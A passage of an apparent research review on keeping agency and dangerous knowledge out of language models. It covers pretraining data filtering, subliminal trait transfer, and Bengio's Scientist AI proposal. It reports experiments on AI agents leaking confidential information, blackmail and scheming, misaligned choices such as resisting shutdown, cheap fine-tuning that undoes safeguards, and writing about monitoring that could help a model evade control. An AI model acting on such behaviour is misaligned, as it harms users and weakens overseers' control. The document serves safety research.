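Fine-tuning examples may also teach an ability instead of revealing it. The few-example experiments on agents had this weakness. One check would be to fine-tune a copy of the model from much earlier in pretraining on the same examples. If both copies improved equally, the examples probably taught the ability. If only the finished model improved, it must already have had something the early copy lacked, though that might be general knowledge rather than the ability itself.

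Fine-tuning hardly works as a test of whether a model has goals of its own. If researchers fine-tune a model on records of an agent that hoards money, and the model then hoards money, they have learned that it can acquire the goal, but not that it had the goal before the fine-tuning.

An easier test is to explain a task in great detail and see whether the model can follow. One LessWrong commenter tried this with a programming puzzle and found that the strongest models of the time could understand the solution but not find it themselves. Weaker models couldn't follow the explanation. The commenter proposed coaching models through general planning in the same way. This would reveal partial ability that a pass-or-fail test would miss, although following a plan is much easier than making one.

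### Looking for goals inside the network

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The Google experiment on subgoals, for example, was convincing because changing an internal state changed what the model did. The commenter who doubted that failed elicitation shows a lack of agency hoped that future interpretability work would show whether a model has it.

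A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Researchers train a probe to detect a particular pattern, and a goal might take a form they didn't anticipate. One sceptic argued that agency is a complex, large-scale property of a network, and that nobody yet has workable definitions of the goals and search processes that are supposed to make it up. Until somebody does, a failed search inside the network, like a failed prompt, may have missed agency that is there. As with fine-tuning, researchers could estimate how strong the evidence from a failed search is by planting goals in some models and checking how often the method finds them.

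### Defining a safe model by a rate

A commenter on MIRI's post about long tasks accepted that nobody can show that a predictor could never produce an agent, and described a weaker property called *goal agnosticism*. A goal-agnostic model has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of the prompt, and randomly sampling its behaviour has a negligible chance of producing a powerful optimiser that resists correction. The commenter thought that most models trained only to predict varied text come close to this, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards do not.

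Sampling can test the part about random behaviour, but n samples can only test it down to a rate of about 3/n. How low a rate counts as negligible depends on how much people use the model. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a billion means about one case a day, and researchers would need 3 billion samples without a case to show that the rate was that low. They would also have to decide what "at random" means. Random strings of tokens are mostly gibberish, and a model could easily pass a test that used them as prompts while behaving very differently with the prompts people write.

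Sampling can't show that a model lacks unconditional preferences, for the same reasons that goals are hard to detect in general. Even a model that met both conditions would offer limited protection, as the commenter acknowledged. A calculator has no preferences about the world, but an engineer can build it into a machine that pursues a goal. A scaffold can use a goal-agnostic model in the same way, and users who want an agent will look for prompts that produce one.

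## What has filtering training data achieved against dangerous knowledge?

If sampling can't prove that a model lacks an ability, developers can try to keep the model from learning it. *Data filtering* means removing selected material from the training data before training. Researchers have tested it mainly on dangerous knowledge, such as facts relevant to biological weapons, or on harmless subjects used as stand-ins.

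Filtering matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo the safeguards that developers add after training. Those safeguards mostly hide knowledge that is still in the network, whereas someone would have to teach the facts to a model that never learned them.

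### How a filter works

A filter scores each document by how likely it is to teach the unwanted subject, and removes those that score above a threshold. Running an accurate enough classifier on the whole web takes a lot of compute, so a screen that needs less compute usually comes first. For this screen, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 documents on their target subject. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, reports in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that the list had about 6,000 terms and the collection being filtered had over 400 million documents.

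The first screen passes any document with fewer than two blocklist terms, which is about 90% of them. The rest go to the classifier, a small network trained on labelled examples, which uses context. This matters because a leaflet about washing salad and a paper about altering a virus may both mention pathogens, but only the paper is on the target subject. The whole process added less than 1% to the training computation.

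The threshold determines which kind of mistake the filter makes more often. Suppose 10,000 documents out of a million are dangerous. With a high threshold, the filter might remove 7,000 of them and 2,000 harmless ones, leaving 3,000 dangerous documents for the model to learn from. With a low threshold, it might miss only 100 dangerous documents but remove 60,000 harmless ones. That is 6% of the harmless material, probably including much of the writing on medicine and vaccines.

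It is also hard to predict which classifier will work best. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six classifiers for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, did best on a set of test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better at answering harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

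The smaller classifier worked better alone, reducing the trained model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so this removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose.

### Removing documents about biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tested for knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with two or more blocklist terms, without using a classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

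The standard multiple-choice test overstated models' knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model assesses each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to decline.

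The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about the removed subject, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think finding good training text might be the harder part. The test questions and documents they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, although nobody knows how good the text has to be.

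Filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and put a scientific abstract containing the answer into each prompt, and the filtered models did well. An agent with a search tool could fill its knowledge gaps in the same way, although a person with the same tool could also look the facts up without the agent. A safeguard added after training, which disrupts the model's processing of the target subject, made the supplied text harder to use, but no combination of defences held up in every test.

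A company that keeps its model's weights private could use the same weakness to its advantage by training one filtered model and giving only vetted users access to a library of sensitive papers.

These results come from text-only models that were weaker than other models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about whether a model could help with practical work. The researchers tried only some ways of recovering the knowledge, and others may be easier.

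### How GPT-2 learned some French

Filtering whole documents works poorly when the unwanted material is scattered through documents about something else. OpenAI's GPT-2 is a small and harmless example. Radford, Wu and colleagues built its training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The dataset contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

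The cleaning process for GPT-2's training data removed pages that weren't in English, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. About 10 megabytes of French remained, or one part in 4,000, according to reading notes that share the GPT-2 paper's title, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Yet GPT-2 learned some basic French, which researchers could bring out by putting examples in the prompt.

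GPT-2 had learned French from fragments inside English pages. On one page, somebody says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and the text adds the English meaning in brackets. Another gives a politician's French slogan followed by its translation. These lines may have taught GPT-2 more than the same amount of untranslated French, because they came with an English translation. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have removed whole English articles because of a few words.

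OpenAI was trying to clean the data, not to prevent GPT-2 from learning French, so a stricter filter might have worked better. But the case shows that a model may need little material to learn an ability.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give GPT-2's ability in French as one reason to filter individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program. One version of the method keeps the medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a placeholder.

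Rathi and Radford tested removing 3% to 50% of the training tokens for models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford measured this by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens replaced, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation that model had used, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They lost a little ability in biology but almost none in subjects further from medicine.

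The advantage carried over to fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with *unlearning*, which trains a finished model to lose unwanted knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover the ability under all of these methods, and unlearning weakened fastest as models grew.

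Rathi and Radford found that token replacement made it easier to teach models when to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, these models refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. Models trained on filtered documents generalised badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

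When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate in larger models, which can learn other subjects from the text that remains, but it reduces overall performance. They also warn that the trend with size could reverse, making filtering less effective in larger models, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter missed or from a handful in its prompt.

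### Removing viruses from protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The database recorded which organism each protein came from, so they could identify the viral proteins. Their strictest filter removed these proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

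Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. One test compared the models' estimates of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.196 higher in the largest unfiltered model than in the smallest. With a slightly narrower filter, which kept the close relatives, the gain was only 0.071, so the filtered models still made about a third of the usual gain by learning from the remaining data. For non-viral proteins, the gain was about 0.23 with or without the filter.

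The damage was also uneven across viral families. In the largest model with the narrower filter, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, counting only families with enough test data. The unfiltered models had been best at this family. Mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. A large average drop therefore doesn't mean that a filter has removed every dangerous part of a subject.

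Even in the 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80 in rented computing time, not counting the work of finding the data. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Larger protein models needed a larger share of the original training data to recover, which is the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found in language models. The cost of recovery in much larger systems is therefore hard to predict.

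Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single architecture and stopped training earlier than the developers of the original protein models did. They measured how well the models predict viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to the risk of misuse.

### Training against the removed documents

Developers can also use the unwanted documents a filter finds instead of discarding them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite their biology documents with false information, then mixed the results into the training data. This added no clear benefit to filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

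Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a method that trains the model to predict the removed documents badly. They again used medicine as the target. A classifier ranked documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the top of the list until 20% of all tokens were gone. Training then continued on the remaining text, but after every 50 steps the program took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the direction that increases the loss. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

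ordinary training: θ ← θ − η∇L

suppression: θ ← θ + cη∇L_F

where θ is the model's weights, η the size of the step, L the loss on the remaining text, L_F the loss on the removed documents and c the strength of suppression. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these counts as multiples of the number needed after document filtering alone.

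| Parameters | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the number of tokens required from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. The loss on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's, but the loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 higher after document filtering alone.

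The twentyfold increase comes to only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Every model in the study caught up with the unfiltered one on medical articles. On medical questions, the suppressed models stayed behind those with document filtering alone throughout fine-tuning, but by the end they were no worse than models trained with token filtering.

Suppression can also make the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If the classifier wrongly selects a useful document, the program may train the model against the document's contents as well as withholding it. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model still learns from it. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they don't claim that the trend extends to larger models or to truly dangerous subjects.

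### What made these targets suitable

All these filters had a narrow target. Virology and medicine make up a limited part of the training data, so a model could still learn almost everything else from the rest. Most of the side effects were in biology, the subject closest to the target.

The relevant material was also fairly easy to recognise. Scientific papers use terms that rarely appear elsewhere, and protein databases record which organism each protein comes from. By contrast, French text got past the filter on GPT-2's training data because it appeared in documents about something else.

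Finally, a model couldn't easily work out the missing facts from the remaining data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models lost little ability with the others, which suggests that the models had learned each family mostly from its own proteins. General knowledge of proteins helped a little but didn't replace the missing examples.

Filters have done less well against broad tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to lead into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models, even after both had safety training. They suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not against tendencies that a model can show without such knowledge. This gives some reason to doubt that filtering would work against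 agency.

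## Could filtering keep agency out of a model?

Filters worked against virology and medicine partly because those subjects are small and have their own vocabulary. Agency would be much harder to filter out, because people pursue goals in nearly everything they write. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that filtered pretraining data to remove agency and then tested whether the model could act. The closest experiments removed text about AI, or removed harmful actions from the records of AI agents, and then measured how the models behaved.

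### What a filter would have to remove

The mildest option is to remove *transcripts of AI agents*. These include logs of commands and results, and the artificial records that developers now add in mid-training. Without them, a base model couldn't learn to act by copying systems that had learned through rewards, but it would still learn from people. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, credits fine-tuning on such records with teaching models to plan, act, check their work and recover from failures, but credits ordinary large-scale pretraining with the prerequisites, such as learning from the prompt. Removing the transcripts would do little harm to a chatbot but would make a coding assistant much worse. A developer who later wanted an agent could also put them back.

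A stricter filter would remove all text about AI, from research papers to films about murderous robots. The model would then learn little about how people expect an AI to behave, so it would be less likely to resist shutdown just because fictional AIs do. It would also learn less about how developers train and monitor models. But it could still learn to plan from text about people, such as generals, cooks and burglars.

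Training a model only on old text is a rough version of this filter. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931. Willison's (2026) blog post of the same name puts its training data at 260 billion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists similar models with cutoffs as early as 1875. The text these models learned from describes no language models and hardly any robots, but it describes many people pursuing goals, such as besieging a town or making a household budget last. Researchers could put talkie in a scaffold and give it tasks that a person in 1930 could do by letter. If it succeeded, that would be good evidence that human writing alone can teach some agentic capability. A failure would be harder to interpret, because talkie learned from much less text than leading models do.

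Removing *plans, instructions and how-to material* would take out recipes, repair manuals, worked solutions and most program code. The training data would then contain far fewer examples of people working out the steps to a goal. It would also contain fewer pages that report which attempt succeeded, so a prompt such as "Here is how I finally fixed my printer" would do less to bring out good actions.

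But plans also appear in text that isn't meant as instructions. "She waited until the guard changed, then went in through the laundry" is a plan for a burglary, written in the past tense. Novels, biographies and trial reports are full of such sentences, so a filter would have to judge sentences instead of whole documents. Even then, a model that knows what hot water does to an egg might work out how to boil one. The filtering would also make the model much less useful, since people want language models to write code, solve problems and explain how to do things.

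The strictest filter would remove everything written by or about people with aims. This would leave hardly any text, because people write for a purpose. The remaining data would be things like temperature logs and footage of falling rocks. A model trained on it couldn't imitate people or infer what a writer wants.

Filtering agents out of the training data would still leave two routes to agency. First, a model might develop an internal optimisation process anyway, as von Oswald and colleagues' small networks did when trained on artificial number sequences, which contained no agents. Second, a developer could use a model of how rocks roll to search for the push that sends a rock to a chosen place. A model trained on filtered data couldn't hold a conversation, but it might still be useful, as models trained only on proteins are.

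The stricter filters would remove much of the text that makes a language model useful, so developers might prefer to keep that text and relabel it. The next section covers relabeling.

### How much would get through?

Suppose a training set contains 10 trillion tokens, and 1% of them belong to agent transcripts. A filter that removes 99% of the transcript tokens would leave 1 billion, about 300 times as much text as the 78 project records that Xiao and colleagues used to make GLM-4.5 a better agent.

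This comparison overstates the leak. The 78 records were an entire fine-tuning set for a model that had already learned a lot about taking actions, while the missed transcripts would make up only about one token in 10,000 of the training data. Still, GPT-2 learned some French from a far smaller dataset in which one part in 4,000 was French.

The filter would also remove some harmless text. If it wrongly removed 2% of the other 9.9 trillion tokens, it would discard 198 billion tokens, about twice as much as the text it was meant to remove.

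Leakage gets worse as the target grows. The shares in the first column of this table are illustrative. In every row, the filter catches 99% of its target and removes nothing else.

| Share of text targeted | Tokens targeted | Tokens missed | Missed tokens as a share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 billion | 1 billion | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 0.11% |
| 30% | 3 trillion | 30 billion | 0.43% |
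| 99% | 9.9 trillion | 99 billion | 49.7% |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if developers tried to remove everything written by or about people with aims. Half of the remaining data would be text they had meant to remove. To get that share down to 1%, the filter could miss only about one targeted token in 10,000. Lowering the filter's threshold, as Rathi and Radford did to make up for labelling errors, doesn't help when there is hardly any text left to learn from.

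### What happened when researchers removed text about AI

Researchers seem to have deliberately tested only one of these four filters in pretraining, the one against text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly.

They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion that included longer and better documents. For the filtered model, a program removed every page that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "RLHF". It also removed pages that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This removed 9.30% of the web text, which the researchers replaced by repeating pages from the rest. They deliberately accepted many false alarms, such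 as a document that was largely an advertisement for a networking course.

Two other models learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories written by language models. Each document described an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own values. The artificial documents covered the same situations as the questions based on articles, but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The final column is for models that had been post-trained and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

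| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Once a model had the good examples, filtering lowered its rate by only 5 percentage points before post-training and 2 afterwards. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered version did slightly worse after post-training (15.6% against 13.2%). Tice and colleagues concluded that the small benefit didn't justify the effort of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

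They suggest this happened because the good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, while the filtered model had been trained on almost no text about an AI in such a position. On a separate personality test, the filtered base model gave manipulative, narcissistic or callous answers more often than the unfiltered one. Its answers were closer to random guessing, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave, including that it should behave well.

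After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer less often than the unfiltered model. The researchers suspect that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But when they added such documents only near the end of base training, the rate of misaligned answers stayed above 42% even after post-training.

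These results concern dispositions, not agentic capability. Each question requires a single choice, and the researchers say their models are too weak to use tools or work in a scaffold. The test measures what a model predicts an AI would choose, so the good examples may mainly have changed the character it plays. A filter could eliminate every misaligned answer without affecting the model's ability to plan. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one, but none of those tests involved acting over many steps.

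The researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The good dispositions were also easy to overturn. All four main models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice.

### Cutting the harmful steps out of agent records

Developers who want a model to act might keep agent transcripts and remove only the harmful parts. Dixit (2026) tested this in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained chat model from Meta.

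Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools. Each record listed the agent's actions and their results, with no written reasoning. Some actions were harmful. In one record, the agent was supposed to analyse students' work, but it also found an unrelated program running on the same computer and slowed it down. Gemini then made the filtered dataset by deleting the harmful actions. From the record about students' work, it deleted the command that slowed the program and two earlier checks that led up to it.

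Dixit also had Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write harmless records from scratch, and used a public collection called ToolACE for comparison. Dixit then gave the fine-tuned models a test, written by Anthropic, in which an agent could leak confidential information.

| Fine-tuning data | How often the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude | 11.0% |
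| Harmless records written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmful records | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the request for harmful behaviour influenced the whole record, perhaps through the choice of tools or the order of the steps, and that the deletions didn't remove this influence. But Gemini's harmless records also raised the leak rate by 10.9 percentage points, more than half of the 20-point rise from the filtered records, so much of the effect didn't depend on a request for harm. The experiment had no control that deleted random steps from harmless records, so we can't tell whether gaps in the records contributed.

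The damage was fairly narrow. Blackmail rates stayed below 3% for every model, and none schemed in separate tests from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. The results come from a single starting model, key tests used only one prompt each, and another language model judged the answers.

The experiment suggests that developers should discard a suspicious record instead of editing it. NVIDIA did this for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), after an audit found that some models used to generate training data had promoted nationalist narratives. A program searched for phrases such as "our values" and removed every record that contained one. A keyword filter like this can catch an attitude expressed in the wording, but not one that shows only in an agent's choices.

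### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up another model's trait from data in which a human reader would see no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue the sequence 192, 437, 362, 144, 711. It answers with more numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else. After fine-tuning on thousands of the remaining replies, a "student" model often names the owl as its favourite animal.

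Cloud and colleagues found that the effect with numbers required the teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and fine-tuning has changed the teacher's by a small amount δ, which makes it love owls. If J describes how the number outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

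δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

To this approximation, copying the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher's change if δ affects the numbers at all, and never moves it away. The student's other outputs can change too, including what it writes about owls. The argument doesn't apply to a model with different starting weights, because the same weight may have a different effect there.

Later experiments suggest that a shared base model strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small base models with different training histories. They counted the students that chose the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than every student in a control group. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students met this standard, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points.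 When the two differed in both initial weights and the order of training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used during fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Feng and colleagues challenge their conclusion, having found that training all the weights also passed on a teacher's preference for cats, though it took far more data. With 25,800 sequences, a student trained this way named cats only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest set of added weights.

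A filter that looks for meaning can't catch a preference hidden in a list of numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's number sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. These still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

However, a preference for cats is a small change to a model that has already learned what a cat is. Learning to plan a trip takes much more information, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model could learn it from a list of numbers. Subliminal learning is therefore a bigger problem for filtering out dispositions than for filtering out agentic capability.

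It probably doesn't explain why Dixit's filter failed, because Gemini wrote the records and the student model was Llama. A closer match is *phantom transfer*, in which a preference passes between different model families through ordinary written answers. Feng and colleagues report that readers can often find subtle traces of the preference in these answers, so a better filter might remove more of the preference.

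### Choosing what to remove by its predicted effect

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a filter that estimates how a dataset would change a model. Before fine-tuning, a language model reads a sample of the data and rates how strongly the data pushes towards a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that fault has appeared after past fine-tuning and how prone the target model already is to it.

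Given one case in which a fault appeared after fine-tuning and one in which it didn't, the forecaster ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time. Leading language models asked to make the forecast directly scored between 48% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then gave the forecasts to a classifier that decided which examples to delete. On 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, this filter led to the smallest increase in misaligned answers for three of the four models tested. For the fourth, it tied with a classifier that had no forecasts. Results were mixed when the filter was compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random. In longer conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, a model's score for such behaviour rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

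This is modest evidence that a better filter can reduce unwanted dispositions. Like the studies of agent records and subliminal learning, it comes from fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can make up the entire dataset. In pretraining, the same examples would be mixed with trillions of other tokens, which might dilute their influence. But a pretraining set can also contain a huge amount of text written by earlier models, and none of these studies measured the combined effect.

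### What filtering could still achieve

Even if filtering can't prevent agency, it might weaken it. Suppose a filter lowers a model's success rate at each step of a task from 95% to 85%. On a 20-step task, its chance of finishing falls from 36% to 4%. This would give some protection against an agent that gets only one attempt, but much less if the task can be retried without consequences, because 50 attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time.

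Filtering might also delay agency until developers can watch it develop. If base models learned little about acting, developers would have to add that ability later, with data they chose. They could test a model as its abilities grew, or leave some versions without that training. They would still need to be cautious about a filtered model that seemed passive, because sampling alone can't show that it lacks an ability. And if they released the weights, anyone with suitable records of agents acting could try to add the missing ability.

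The most promising target may be specific knowledge that would help an agent evade control. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network would need some understanding of what training selects for before it would behave well just to protect its own objective. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed writing about how people monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. Such writing is specialised and fairly easy to recognise, like the biology text that O'Brien and colleagues successfully removed. Removing it would make the model less useful for AI safety work, and the model might still guess that somebody is monitoring it. An agent with web access could also look up the details, so developers would have to restrict what it reads after training too.

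## Can a predictor be trained on data about agents and stay non-agentic?

Developers could keep text about agents in the training data but change what the model learns from it. The most developed proposal of this kind is *Scientist AI*, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the research organisation he founded. A Scientist AI would learn from text full of people's plans, threats and wishes, but treat all of it as evidence about the world. It would answer questions with probabilities, and ordinary program code around it would take any actions.

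### Why answering questions isn't automatically safe

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on the answers. In their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, Bengio and colleagues point out that this influence would be dangerous if the system aimed for long-term accuracy, since it could then improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. They propose several safeguards to keep the system from developing that aim.

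One proposal for keeping a predictor non-agentic is to train it only on a fixed dataset, as ordinary pretraining does, so that influencing the world can't improve its score. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

Every question should also have only one correct answer. A conditional probability is a ratio:

p(A | B) = p(A and B) / p(B)

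If the premise B is impossible, the ratio is 0/0, and any answer fits the data equally well. A hidden goal could then determine the answer without reducing accuracy. Under this design, the predictor would therefore refuse to answer questions with impossible premises. It could also refuse those with very unlikely premises, especially where the answer might cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues also expect hidden goals to be improbable from the start, because the system would favour short theories of the world. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This is less reassuring for a system that models people, because its theories must already describe how people plan, and applying that description to another goal might take only a few more bits. Bengio and colleagues call for more research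 on this threat.

### Turning text into evidence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses these ideas in a mathematical argument about one component, the *Predictor*. Before training it, developers would rewrite the text in its training data as a record of who said what, a step called *contextualisation*.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "I must not be shut down." An ordinary language model learns to continue it, and so practises writing what someone determined to survive would say next. Contextualisation turns the sentence into a record that its author wrote those words on a certain date and website. That record is true whatever the author meant. The Predictor's task is to explain it, and one good explanation might be that the author was writing a story about a robot.

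Most text would become records of this kind, called *communication acts*. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter the data as facts. If a guest writes that a hotel pool was freezing, the data records that the guest wrote this, and the predictor has to infer the pool's temperature. Suppose that 30% of hotel pools are cold, and that guests complain of a freezing pool in 60% of reviews of hotels with cold pools and 10% of reviews of hotels with warm ones. One such complaint raises the probability that the pool is cold from 30% to 72%.

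Whenever somebody claims that the pool was cold, the design requires the Predictor to consider "the pool was cold" as a possible cause of the claim, so that it learns about pools as well as reviews. Another trained component, the *Explainer*, generates other possible causes, such as a guest's anger about the bill. A user can then ask either what a guest would say or what is true.

However, most of the data would consist of claims, so the Predictor might learn to treat "the pool was cold" as if it meant "people would say the pool was cold". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning instead, because a single fact can explain many records, including reviews in several languages and a thermometer reading. They present this as an assumption that researchers should test, for example by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates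 a question.

Nobody can run that test until someone builds the contextualisation process, for which the paper gives only a list of requirements. Sorting the web this way would be a large task with many doubtful cases. For example, a laboratory's published temperature reading might be a measurement or only a claim to have made one. The paper treats doubtful cases as claims.

Contextualisation also leaves the Predictor able to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would keep all of an ordinary language model's predictive power, because a user could ask for the probability of each possible next word in somebody's text. A program could use those probabilities to write the next line for the author who must not be shut down. So contextualisation changes the system's default behaviour, but anyone who asks for these probabilities can still use it as a language model.

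### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor's training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means that the effects of a prediction may not influence the training objective, the updates to the weights or the choice between finished versions. If a forecast that a bank will fail comes true because it frightened the depositors, developers may not keep that version of the Predictor for its accuracy. They also may not reward answers for pleasing users, as developers do when they train chatbots on human feedback.

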